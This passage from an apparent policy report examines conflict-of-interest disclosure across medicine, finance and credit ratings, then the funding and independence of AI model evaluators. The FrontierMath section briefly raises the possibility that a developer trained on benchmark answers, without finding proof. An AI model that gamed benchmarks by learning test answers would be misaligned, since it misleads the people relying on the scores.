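Barrios and colleagues assumed that readers expected 39% of papers to be conflicted, the actual share in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, from 2019 to 2023. (Their estimate of the loss of value is also 39%, by coincidence.) They did not ask readers what share they expected, and few ordinary Americans can have known the real one. If readers expected no conflicts, the loss of value would equal the fall in trust, 28%. *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where one of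 the researchers works, reports that a broader definition put the share at 65%, which would make the loss 53%.

For each specific conflict, the researchers used the share of papers with that conflict. These shares are smaller, so the two measures are closer.

| Disclosed conflict | Fall in trust | Estimated loss of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company that supplied the data may review the results first | 52% | 58% |
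| Author who finds CEOs underpaid is seeking a seat on a company board | 42% | 47% |
| Consulting fee from an interested company | 40% | 41% |
| Research grant from an interested company | 34% | 35% |
| Data are private | 20% | 24% |
| Findings agree with the author's earlier work | 12% | 13% |

Readers worry more about control over the research than about payment. Trust rose by 12% when the company supplying the data had given up its right to review the paper.

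Readers' behavior may not match their survey answers. Barrios and colleagues found no significant difference in citations between conflicted and unconflicted papers in either of the two economics journals they checked. They also cite a 2023 study by Leuz and colleagues, which found that disclosing a conflict made a paper 7% to 16.5% less likely to be included in a database of important research for family doctors. Barrios and colleagues suspect that people are reluctant to punish powerful colleagues, which would hide some of their distrust. But the survey participants knew it was about conflicts of interest, which may have made them sound more suspicious than they are.

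Economists were also more forgiving of conflicts in their own field. When a researcher who had received $1 million in consulting fees wrote a study on a trading strategy, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms. For a study of a supermarket merger by a paid expert witness, trust fell by 39% among financial economists and by 23% among the competition specialists. The two groups can't both be right that the other field's conflicts are more serious, even if each knows its own field better. Barrios and colleagues conclude that researchers underestimate the bias of their close colleagues.

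### How large should the discount be?

A large discount is a mistake only if the bias is small. To find out how biased conflicted research is, Barrios and colleagues combined 53 medical articles on industry funding. Overall, the odds that a study reported a significant result in the sponsor's favour were 1.39 times as high with industry funding as without it. The type of study mattered a great deal:

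| Type of study | Odds ratio | Chance of a favourable result if funded, assuming 50% if not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trials | 1.26 | 56% |
| Studies of cost-effectiveness | 2.09 | 67% |
| Observational studies | 22.4 | 96% |

If bias accounts for the whole excess, about one in ten favourable results from funded randomised trials would not have appeared without the funding, compared with nearly half from funded observational studies. These may be overestimates, since companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs.

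On these figures, the doctors in Kesselheim's study went too far when they discounted a rigorous trial for industry funding about as much as a weak one. A reader who discounted every funded study by the same amount would be unfair to good trials and too trusting of observational research. The useful information is how the researchers did the study, which a funding statement leaves out.

By this measure, readers can also discount too little. Barrios and colleagues applied their model to research on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to stimulate the economy. All the studies by central bank employees found a significant effect on output, while only half of the independent studies did. The model implies that a well-informed reader's trust should fall by 16% after learning that an author works for a central bank. Trust fell by only 8% in the closest case in their survey, which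 described an author who had been an expert witness for the US Department of Justice and did not mention pay.

### Marking down good advice

Most experiments on disclosure involve bad advice, so any extra suspicion looks useful. Sah and Feiler ran six experiments, with 1,766 participants in total, in which most of the advice was good. In the first, 374 people chose between two investment portfolios, one with an expected value of $17 and the other $13. An adviser recommended the better one to everyone. Half of the participants also learned that the adviser would get $10 if they chose it.

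This disclosure raised the share of people who wanted a different adviser from 14% to 33%. It also lowered the share who chose the better portfolio from 93% to 85% (p = 0.04). The effect on trust persisted among participants who could see every possible outcome and check the advice themselves. In that group, 13% took the worse portfolio with disclosure and 4% without it.

Sah and Feiler call this the disclosure penalty. They think people ask what sort of person would have such a conflict, as well as whether the advice is sound. A second experiment measured the distrust in dollars. Participants could take a guaranteed sum or accept whatever share of $10 the adviser had decided to leave them. Although the earlier advice had been good, those who had seen a disclosure would settle for a guaranteed $3.13 on average, while the others required $3.69.

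Disclosure increased distrust only slightly more when the advice was bad than when it was good. In another experiment, the adviser earned the bonus if the client took the worse portfolio. When the adviser recommended that portfolio, disclosure raised the share of clients who wanted another adviser from 32% to 56%. The increase was 24 percentage points, compared with 19 when the adviser earned the bonus for good advice. Clients seem to have reacted mainly to the adviser's stake in the recommendation.

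Clients did notice when an adviser gave up money. When the adviser recommended the better portfolio and lost the bonus, disclosure made no real difference to how many clients wanted a new adviser (20% with disclosure, 19% without). Sah and Feiler argue that two effects cancelled out, because clients disliked the conflict but admired the sacrifice. To separate these effects, the researchers told some clients that the adviser had no control over the bonus scheme. Only 7% of these clients wanted a new adviser, compared with 18% of those who received an ordinary disclosure.

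The effect also appeared in a hypothetical medical case, in which a doctor advised a parent against an unnecessary scan. Parents were more willing to listen in future to a doctor who mentioned that the hospital, like most others, was paid for each scan. Few conflicted advisers can benefit in this way, because they would have to recommend the option that pays them less.

These participants all read the advice online, so they could reject it without facing anyone. This probably explains why disclosure made them less likely to take good advice, while it made the choosers in Pittsburgh more likely to take bad advice. Participants also knew almost nothing else about their advisers. A patient who has seen the same doctor for years may overlook a fee that would put off a new patient, or may feel more betrayed by it.

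## What happened when disclosure was required in real markets?

When governments have required disclosure, advisers and the companies that pay them have usually changed their behavior more than audiences have. American doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs after drug companies had to report payments to them, and most of the drop came before patients could look the payments up. In India, insurance agents recommended one unsuitable product less often once they had to reveal their commission on it, but many switched to another unsuitable product whose commission they could still hide. This evidence is harder to interpret than laboratory evidence because governments often introduce disclosure together with other rules, such as bans on gifts.

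### What doctors prescribed

In July 2009, Massachusetts began requiring drug companies to report their payments to doctors, four years before the national Sunshine Act took effect. Companies had to report every payment of $50 or more, with its purpose and the recipient's name. From November 2010, anyone could search the reports online.

In *Let the Sunshine In*, Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020) used insurance claims to compare doctors in the border counties of Massachusetts with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. They measured how much prescribing changed on each side and subtracted one change from the other, so anything that affected both sides equally would cancel out. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and most of the studies of doctors below use it.

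*Are Disclosure Laws Having an Impact on the Physician Pattern of Prescribing* (2020), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, reports that Massachusetts doctors prescribed 46% to 54% fewer branded statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), 50% to 56% fewer branded antidepressants and 31% to 32% fewer branded antipsychotics than doctors across the state border.

Disclosure may not have caused all of this. Prescriptions of generic drugs in the same classes also fell, by 25% to 33%, although makers of generics do not usually pay doctors. The researchers suggest that the law made doctors more careful about over-diagnosis in general, but something else in Massachusetts may have reduced all kinds of prescribing. For example, if another factor cut prescriptions of both generic and branded statins by 30%, and branded prescriptions fell by 50% in total, the payment law would explain a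 further fall of only about 29% (0.50 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.71).

The size of the effect is also unclear. *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites the same paper for a fall of just 11% in branded statin prescriptions. The method of calculation might explain the gap. Many doctors write no new prescriptions for branded statins in a given month, and zero has no logarithm, so Li and colleagues added one to every monthly count, a method they attribute to Guo's paper. This makes percentage changes look smaller. A fall from 0.30 prescriptions a month to 0.15 is 50%, but adding one turns it into a fall from 1.30 to 1.15, which is only 12%.

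Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, studied the same law using 262 drugs in nine classes. According to Li and colleagues, they found that branded prescribing fell by 6.4%. The drop came mainly from doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs before the law, and it was larger for drugs with large sales forces. It began before the state released any data, so patients reacting to the reports can't have caused it. Chao and Larkin suggest that some doctors changed their habits to avoid looking biased.

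Li and colleagues studied the national law, using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont as the comparison group because those states already had their own laws. They followed 1,249 doctors in counties on either side of those states' borders from 2011 to 2015 and counted their new prescriptions for branded statins.

| Doctors newly covered by disclosure | Change in new branded statin prescriptions |
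| --- | --- |
| All, after the government proposed the rule (December 2011 to July 2013) | −2.2% |
| All, after companies began recording payments (August 2013 to December 2015) | −7.3% |
| The third with the highest drug spending in 2011, after recording began | About −15% |
| The other two-thirds, after recording began | No significant change |

By August 2014, the month before the payments went online, branded prescriptions were 10.9% lower than in November 2011, relative to the comparison group. Publication brought little further change. As in Massachusetts, doctors changed their prescribing before the public could see the payments.

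Generic prescriptions did not change significantly, which makes this result more believable than the fall in all kinds of prescribing in Massachusetts. But if doctors prescribed fewer branded statins without prescribing more generic ones, some patients who would have benefited from a statin may have gone without. Li and colleagues found no sign that doctors had stopped treating healthier patients in particular, though they could not rule out harm.

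The newest study found almost no effect. In 2021 the government extended the Sunshine Act to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and clinical nurse specialists. *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications* (Nadeem, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared about 440,000 of these clinicians with about 810,000 physicians, whom the law already covered. It estimated that the extension raised the share of generic prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, which the researchers considered too small to matter.

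Even that positive estimate depends on a statistical adjustment for the two groups' different trends before 2021. Without it, the estimate would be negative, because the average generic share rose by 2.27 points among the newly covered clinicians and by 2.58 points among physicians. There was also less for disclosure to change. Newly covered clinicians who took industry money received about $500 a year on average, compared with about $2,700 for physicians, and already wrote about 85% of their prescriptions for generics.

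Li and colleagues found that the national database affected prescribing, so Lexchin's (2026) review, *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest*, goes too far in saying there is no evidence that it has. But Li and colleagues studied only one class of drugs in a few border counties, for the first two and a half years after reporting began.

### What companies paid

Doctors might have prescribed fewer branded drugs because they took less money or because they resisted its influence more. To find out whether payments fell, researchers need to know what companies paid in states without a disclosure law, which companies normally keep private. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) uses data from 12 drug companies, most of which had to publish their payments nationwide after legal action. The data cover $316 million paid to about 317,000 doctors between 2009 and 2011.

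Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont published records of companies' payments to doctors. Maine, West Virginia, California and the District of Columbia had companies report payments to the authorities, who kept the information confidential. Payments under $100 were lower in the states with public disclosure, but payments to doctors who accepted more than $100 were higher. In the places with confidential reporting, payments looked the same as in places with no disclosure law.

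Chen and colleagues explain the larger payments with a simple model. Publicity makes doctors more reluctant to take money, so a company has to offer them more. It will do this for a doctor who can increase sales a lot, perhaps by giving talks to colleagues, but not for one who can add little. Disclosure therefore eliminates small payments and raises large ones.

Gift bans could also explain the fall in small payments. *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) compares state laws and shows that all three states with public disclosure also banned or limited gifts. Chen and colleagues partly address this using Massachusetts, which had banned gifts and collected reports for more than a year before it put the reports online in November 2010. After that, the number of payments fell and their average size rose, although the ban had not changed. This is better evidence that publicity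 itself made a difference, but it comes from one state.

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, studied how the national law affected the meals and travel that four large companies paid for doctors to receive. They compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states that did not. After the national law, nearly 900 fewer doctors a year accepted meals in the average neighbouring state, relative to the state that already had a law. Travel payments did not change significantly.

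In their 2025 paper, the same researchers paired Massachusetts with Maryland instead, and found that travel payments in Maryland fell by 44% relative to Massachusetts. They conclude that the strict Massachusetts law had already reduced these payments, while weaker laws in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia had little effect. Their figures don't really support this ranking, because the comparison for Minnesota implies an even larger fall of 51% in its partner state, Idaho, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Each comparison uses only two states and four years of data.

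In several studies, the largest payments continued after disclosure. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found that popular doctors and heavy prescribers still received high consulting and speaking fees. Lexchin cites an analysis of 2014 to 2018 in which payments fell for doctors who received less than $50,000 a year but stayed the same or rose for those who received more. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Chao and Larkin found that disclosure had no effect on some doctors and suggest that outright bans may be necessary.

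Sah and Loewenstein expected disclosure to put more pressure on advisers as payments grew, but the advisers in their experiments could not bargain for more money. A doctor who is valuable to a drug company can bargain, and may accept the embarrassment of disclosure if the fee is large enough. If large payments cause most of the bias, a fall in the number of doctors who take money will make disclosure seem to protect patients more than it does.

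### Mortgage brokers

In July 2002 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that mortgage brokers tell borrowers about the yield spread premium, which a lender pays to a broker who arranges a loan at a higher interest rate than the lender would otherwise require. This payment gives the broker a reason to recommend an expensive loan.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested the proposed disclosure of mortgage brokers' compensation for the Federal Trade Commission. In a controlled experiment, more than 500 recent mortgage customers compared loans, some with the disclosure and some without. The disclosure confused customers and led a significant proportion to choose a more expensive loan than they needed to. It also biased them against brokers' loans, even when those loans cost the same as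 or less than a direct lender's.

The FTC staff objected that brokers would have to disclose this payment but other lenders would not. In an invented example, a broker's loan costs $4,000 in total and a bank's costs $4,300. The broker must disclose a $1,500 payment, which is already included in the $4,000. The bank may make just as much from its own loan but doesn't have to disclose it. A borrower who adds the $1,500 to the broker's price, or is put off by it, will choose the bank and pay $300 more.

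Disclosure changed these borrowers' choices, but for the worse. Like the people in Sah and Feiler's experiments who rejected good investment advice, they reacted to the payment instead of the quality of the offer. The experiment involved no brokers, however, so it could not measure any benefit from brokers offering cheaper loans in response to the rule, as some might in a real market.

### Life-insurance agents in India

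For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2013), Anagol, Cole and Sarkar trained people to pose as customers and visit life-insurance agents in India, who did not know they were being studied. The researchers could judge the advice directly because one common product was almost always a bad buy.

Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies during a set period. Whole-life insurance combines this cover with savings and costs much more. One popular savings policy from the state-owned insurer cost 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years, while a term policy with the same cover cost 2,767 rupees a year. A customer who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates would have 50% more after 25 years than the savings policy paid, and better cover in the meantime. Yet only 9% of agents in a pilot test recommended term insurance to customers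 who asked for cover against risk and said they preferred to save in a bank. Agents earned far more commission on the savings policies.

From 1 July 2010, India's insurance regulator required agents to disclose their commission, but only on unit-linked policies, which are similar to whole-life insurance but invest the savings in shares. Agents already had to tell customers the total charges, so the only new information was how much of those charges went to the agent. This makes the rule an unusually good test of the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest, separate from the effect of disclosing a price.

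The researchers sent customers to ask about unit-linked policies just before and just after the change. Agents recommended such a policy in 80% to 90% of visits before the change, but the figure dropped immediately afterwards to between 40% and 65%. It fell by an average of 25 percentage points, or 19 after adjusting for differences between the agents and meeting places in the two periods. Recommendations of ordinary whole-life insurance, whose commissions were high and still hidden, rose by about 17 points. Agents were no more likely to recommend term insurance, so the advice did not improve.

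Half of the customers, chosen at random, also asked about the commission they would be paying. Asking made no detectable difference to what agents recommended, before or after the rule. Agents seem to have been avoiding the disclosure itself, whether or not the customer seemed to care about commissions. Because the customers were acting, the study could not show whether real customers would have discounted the advice.

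The before-and-after comparison has weaknesses. Agents for the state-owned insurer made up a larger share of the later visits, and the rule applied everywhere at once, so there were no unaffected agents to compare with. But recommendations of unit-linked policies fell even among the state insurer's agents alone, and they fell suddenly when the rule changed, so the rule seems the most likely cause.

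Some agents may also have given poor advice because they believed in what they sold, a problem that disclosing commissions can't correct. The official study guide for trainee agents described whole-life insurance as a unique product that customers could not replicate. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) added a survey of agents to the final version of their study to examine how far limited knowledge of the products, as well as commissions, explained poor advice.

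Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules should cover all the products a seller could substitute for one another. Their evidence doesn't show what a broader rule would achieve, because nobody tested one. Such a rule would stop agents from avoiding disclosure by switching products, as these agents did, but they might then disclose every commission and still recommend the product that paid them the most.

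### Stock analysts

After Enron collapsed, new American rules in 2002 required analysts' research reports to disclose their firms' financial ties to the companies they covered. Each report also had to state what share of the firm's ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell", and how many of the companies in each group were its investment-banking clients. The same rules stopped bankers from supervising analysts. In 2003, ten large firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and separate their research from their banking under the Global Settlement.

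Kadan and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared analysts' recommendations before and after these reforms. Optimistic recommendations became less common and more informative to investors, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Recommendations as a whole became less informative. Many firms also replaced a five-level rating scale with a three-level one.

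Share prices had been falling since 2000, which would have made analysts gloomier even without the reforms. Kadan and colleagues therefore also compared analysts whose firms had ties to a company with analysts whose firms did not, since both groups faced the same market. Analysts with ties became less biased after the reforms, though some bias remained. They were no more likely than the others to issue optimistic recommendations, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones.

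We can't tell how much of this came from disclosure. Having to publish their share of "buy" ratings gave firms a reason to issue fewer of them. But analysts may have stopped favoring their firms' clients because bankers lost power over their pay. The reforms took effect within about a year of each other and affected the same people, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

There is better evidence on how investors used information about these conflicts, mostly from before the reforms. In *Are Small Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations, using trade size to distinguish large investors, such as funds, from small ones.

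| Analyst's recommendation | Large investors | Small investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

Large investors in effect treated every recommendation as one level lower than stated, while small investors took recommendations literally. Large investors discounted recommendations further when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares, which means it had been paid to sell them to the public, but small investors did not.

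Small investors went wrong even though underwriting ties were already public. This supports Cain's prediction that disclosure helps institutional investors more than ordinary people. But small investors may not have known where to look, or may have had too little money at stake to make the search worthwhile. A notice printed on the report would spare them the search, but they would still have to work out how much to discount the recommendations, which large investors could learn from long experience with analysts.

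### Credit rating agencies

The big credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they openly switched to charging bond issuers, so the entire market had known about the conflict of interest for more than thirty years before the financial crisis of 2008.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) measured the effect of charging issuers instead of investors by comparing two agencies that switched at different times. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to Moody's level, but only for bonds with a higher expected fee or lower credit quality, where the conflict was more serious. The bias appeared even though everyone could see who was paying.

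The rating failures before 2008 were far larger. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for the US government. Some of this was error rather than bias from the conflict of interest. The agencies' models underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake.

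Investors discounted the ratings somewhat. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during the 2004–2006 boom, buyers demanded higher returns on mortgage securities from large issuers than on similar securities from small ones. Agencies had more reason to please large issuers, who brought them more business. The large issuers' securities later lost more value, which suggests that buyers were right to discount the ratings but should have discounted them more.

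Many buyers also had reasons to accept a rating they did not fully trust. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and some funds could buy only securities with high ratings. These investors also had few other agencies to turn to.

The crisis was only a partial test of disclosure. Investors knew that issuers paid the agencies, but usually not how much a particular rating cost or whether the issuer had first approached another agency and disliked its rating. More detailed disclosure might have helped them more. But even though investors knew about the basic conflict, issuers still chose the agency, and an agency that gave stricter ratings still risked losing business.

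### How other remedies compare

Researchers have paid much less attention to remedies that reduce or remove the conflict than to disclosure. Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest*, surveyed research on policies to address industry influence in biomedical science. They call for evaluations of policies other than disclosure and more attention to the conditions that create conflicts. Without such evaluations, the weaknesses of disclosure are not enough to show that another policy would work better.

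The systematic review *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management* includes a 2020 study by Eisenberg and colleagues of opioid prescribing at American academic medical centres. The study allows a direct comparison because the centres had different combinations of four policies, covering gifts and meals, speaking and consulting fees, access for sales representatives, and disclosure.

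| Policy at the medical centre | Change in the volume of opioids prescribed |
| --- | --- |
| Disclosure requirement | −2.5% |
| Ban on sales representatives | −4.7% |
| At least three of the four policies | −3.0% |
| All four policies | −8.8% |

Prescribing of brand-name opioids that companies were actively marketing fell by 6.3% with a disclosure requirement and by 11.0% with a ban on sales representatives. The ban seems to have reduced prescribing more, but the estimates for it are less certain and were not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Centres with strict policies may also have had more cautious doctors to begin with.

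Studies of state laws have found similar results. Cheng and colleagues cite research by King and Bearman, which found that gift bans slowed the spread of new drugs more than disclosure alone did. They also cite a study by Pham-Kanter and colleagues, which found that reporting laws in Maine and West Virginia had a negligible effect on prescribing of branded drugs. Neither state published what individual doctors received, so that study doesn't show whether public disclosure would change prescribing.

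Smaller organisations have tried their own restrictions, usually without measuring the results. Lexchin describes clinics in the United States, Canada and Australia that turned away sales representatives, free lunches or drug samples. The only one with a formal evaluation of the effect on prescribing was a Brisbane practice where seven part-time doctors limited their contact with representatives. They prescribed significantly more generics three months later, and still did at nine months. But one practice that chose to change its own policy is weak evidence of what would happen if a government imposed the policy on everyone.

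Britain and Australia announced bans on commissions for independent financial advisers, to take effect in 2012. Anagol and colleagues tested competition as a milder remedy. Some customers in their study told the agent that another agent had suggested a product, and others said a friend had. When a customer needed term insurance but leaned towards whole-life insurance, agents who heard about a rival were 10 percentage points more likely to recommend term insurance. Most of these agents recommended it in addition to whole-life insurance, so a customer who followed their advice would still have bought the expensive policy.

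## What do AI evaluators disclose about their funding?

Several of the best-known evaluators of AI models publish their funding sources, but they mostly do so by choice and decide for themselves what to count. METR, a non-profit, takes nothing from AI developers except free use of their models. Transluce, another non-profit, received more than a third of its 2025 revenue from people who work at two AI developers. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates models for a developer that pays it directly.

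All three are third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test an AI developer's models or safety practices. Their readers include governments, customers and journalists trying to judge whether a new model is safe. They often first see an evaluator's findings in a system card, the developer's document describing a new model and its test results.

### Who runs the tests

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, examined 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. It linked each evaluation to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were internal. The rest came from a small group of outside evaluators that appear repeatedly in different developers' system cards. Some of these evaluators receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

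A small set of foundations, companies and government bodies also supplies much of the outside evaluators' money. Some overlap is bound to occur when there are few evaluators and few funders, but the researchers found the funding significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. This concentration makes each funder more important, because an evaluator that loses one has few others to approach.

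The researchers could count only the money that evaluators and funders disclose. Suppose that four out of ten evaluators take developers' money but only two disclose it. The researchers would count two conflicts of interest. If a new rule made the other two disclose it as well, the count would double although nobody had taken any more money. For the same reason, evaluators that are open about their funding can look more conflicted than those that aren't.

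Developers also write the system cards, so the map leaves out any outside test they chose not to mention. And counting tests gives a quick automated test the same weight as an investigation lasting months. The 68% figure therefore shows who does most of the tests, but not how heavily developers rely on their own tests when deciding whether to release a model.

Developers usually choose their outside evaluators too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is slightly overstated, because government institutes also test models. But when developers choose, a strict evaluator risks losing work to a more lenient one, as in credit ratings.

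### Evaluators that live on donations

METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

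METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". Developers charge for the use of their models by the token, a unit of text, so free tokens amount to free use. It would be odd to charge a charity for using a model to test it, but METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money. Its funding statement gives no dollar value for the tokens, so readers can't tell how large this benefit is compared with its donations.

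METR also includes disclosures in individual evaluations. Its summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 opens with a note on independence, in which METR (2026) explains that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic's chance to edit the text may matter more to readers than the lack of payment. When Barrios and colleagues surveyed economists and the public, a company's right to review results reduced trust in a paper more than a consulting fee did. A reader who learned only that METR was unpaid would miss the more worrying part of the arrangement. The same is true of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to redact.

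Refusing developers' money does not remove personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic. Those rules concern particular people and relationships, so the comparison depends on who at METR is close to whom at Anthropic. METR's statement doesn't include those details, and publishing them would mean describing employees' private lives.

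Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026. These donations came with no restrictions on their use. Neither company gave Transluce money directly, and Transluce had not carried out any paid evaluations, although its policy allows them if it discloses the payment.

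There is a reasonable case for accepting donations from AI company employees. An Anthropic employee who donates to an outside watchdog may want it to be tough, and the donors have no contract that would let them influence a report. But these employees often own shares in their employer, and they may give less to an evaluator whose findings threaten the company. METR and Transluce apparently disagree about how far an employee's gift should count as the company's money.

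The percentages would be more useful if readers knew how many people gave. If 200 Anthropic employees gave the 32%, Transluce could offend a few of them and lose little funding, but if one person gave it all, losing that donor would mean losing the whole 32%. Transluce's definition also counts only people who worked for a developer when they donated, so the total would exclude a wealthy former employee who left the month before and still owned shares.

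Transluce promises to disclose with its findings whether it has received money from the developer it is evaluating, that developer's immediate competitors or the employees of either. Because employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI have donated to it, almost every report it publishes on a frontier model would probably carry such a notice. The notice would be accurate, but it would not help readers decide which reports to trust less.

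Some of Transluce's rules go beyond disclosure. It will not accept money that gives a funder editorial control, and it does not hold shares in AI developers. Staff must report potential conflicts when they work on evaluations meant for public accountability. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in it, cannot evaluate its systems. This rule also covers interests held through a spouse, partner or dependent.

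### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to "embedded" evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. By October it had begun giving a METR team this access and was also using Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as evaluators. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that journalists began to question the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expanded this kind of work.

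Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic is the closest so far to the issuer-pays system that credit rating agencies use. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead a programme that includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

Anthropic announced its evaluation deal with Accenture and conceded that it was not ideal. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it would prefer pooled or government funding, neither of which exists yet.

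The evaluation fee may be the smaller part of Accenture's conflict of interest. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in equal yearly payments, each payment would equal only about 0.3% of Accenture's 2025 revenue of about $70 billion. But Accenture also makes money by helping other businesses use Anthropic's models. The two companies formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Stanciuc adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

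In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A company of Accenture's size can plausibly claim not to depend on Anthropic. It would have more trouble meeting the conditions that the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published on the day Anthropic announced the deal. Under those conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies.

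OpenAI has its own embedded assessors, and in November 2026 it named Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

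Readers can't adjust for Goodfire's conflicts as easily as for a doctor's recruitment fee, because Goodfire may have reasons to lean in either direction. An evaluator with an investor at Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI, but an evaluator that wants more work from OpenAI could gain from a mild report. A reader who knew about both relationships would have good reason to be cautious, but would not know whether to assume that OpenAI's models were safer or more dangerous than the report suggested.

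### FrontierMath

In the best-known case of late disclosure, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, had agreed to keep its funding secret. In November 2024, it released FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares models on original math problems written by professional mathematicians. The best models at first solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%.

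That same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark. It had not previously told the public, or many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems, that OpenAI had paid for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and a developer could raise a model's score by training it on the answers. OpenAI had promised not to do this, but only verbally.

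The arrangement became controversial in January 2025, after a contributor complained about it online. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly did not know OpenAI would have special access. Most were unsure whether they would have contributed if they had known.

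There is no good evidence that OpenAI's funding made Epoch's findings more favorable to OpenAI. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced. The gap did not prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public version differed from the model OpenAI had tested, and the two tests may have used different amounts of computing power and different problems.

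Secrecy still did harm. It denied contributors the chance to refuse, and most people who read about the 25% score did not know that the company reporting it had funded the test and seen the answers. Epoch AI now openly lists large AI companies such as Google among the organisations it works for.

A fixed disclosure rule might have helped Epoch in its negotiations. Without one, an evaluator has to ask permission to reveal its funder, and a large client can refuse. If every credible evaluator had to make the same disclosure, OpenAI could not have avoided it by hiring a different evaluator.

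### What AEF-1 requires

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. Transluce, an AI evaluator, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, so evaluators are setting standards for their own field.

Three of its requirements deal most directly with conflicts of interest:

- **Control (2.2).** The developer being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
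- **Published policy (2.3).** The evaluator must publish a conflict of interest policy for its independent evaluations and put it into practice.
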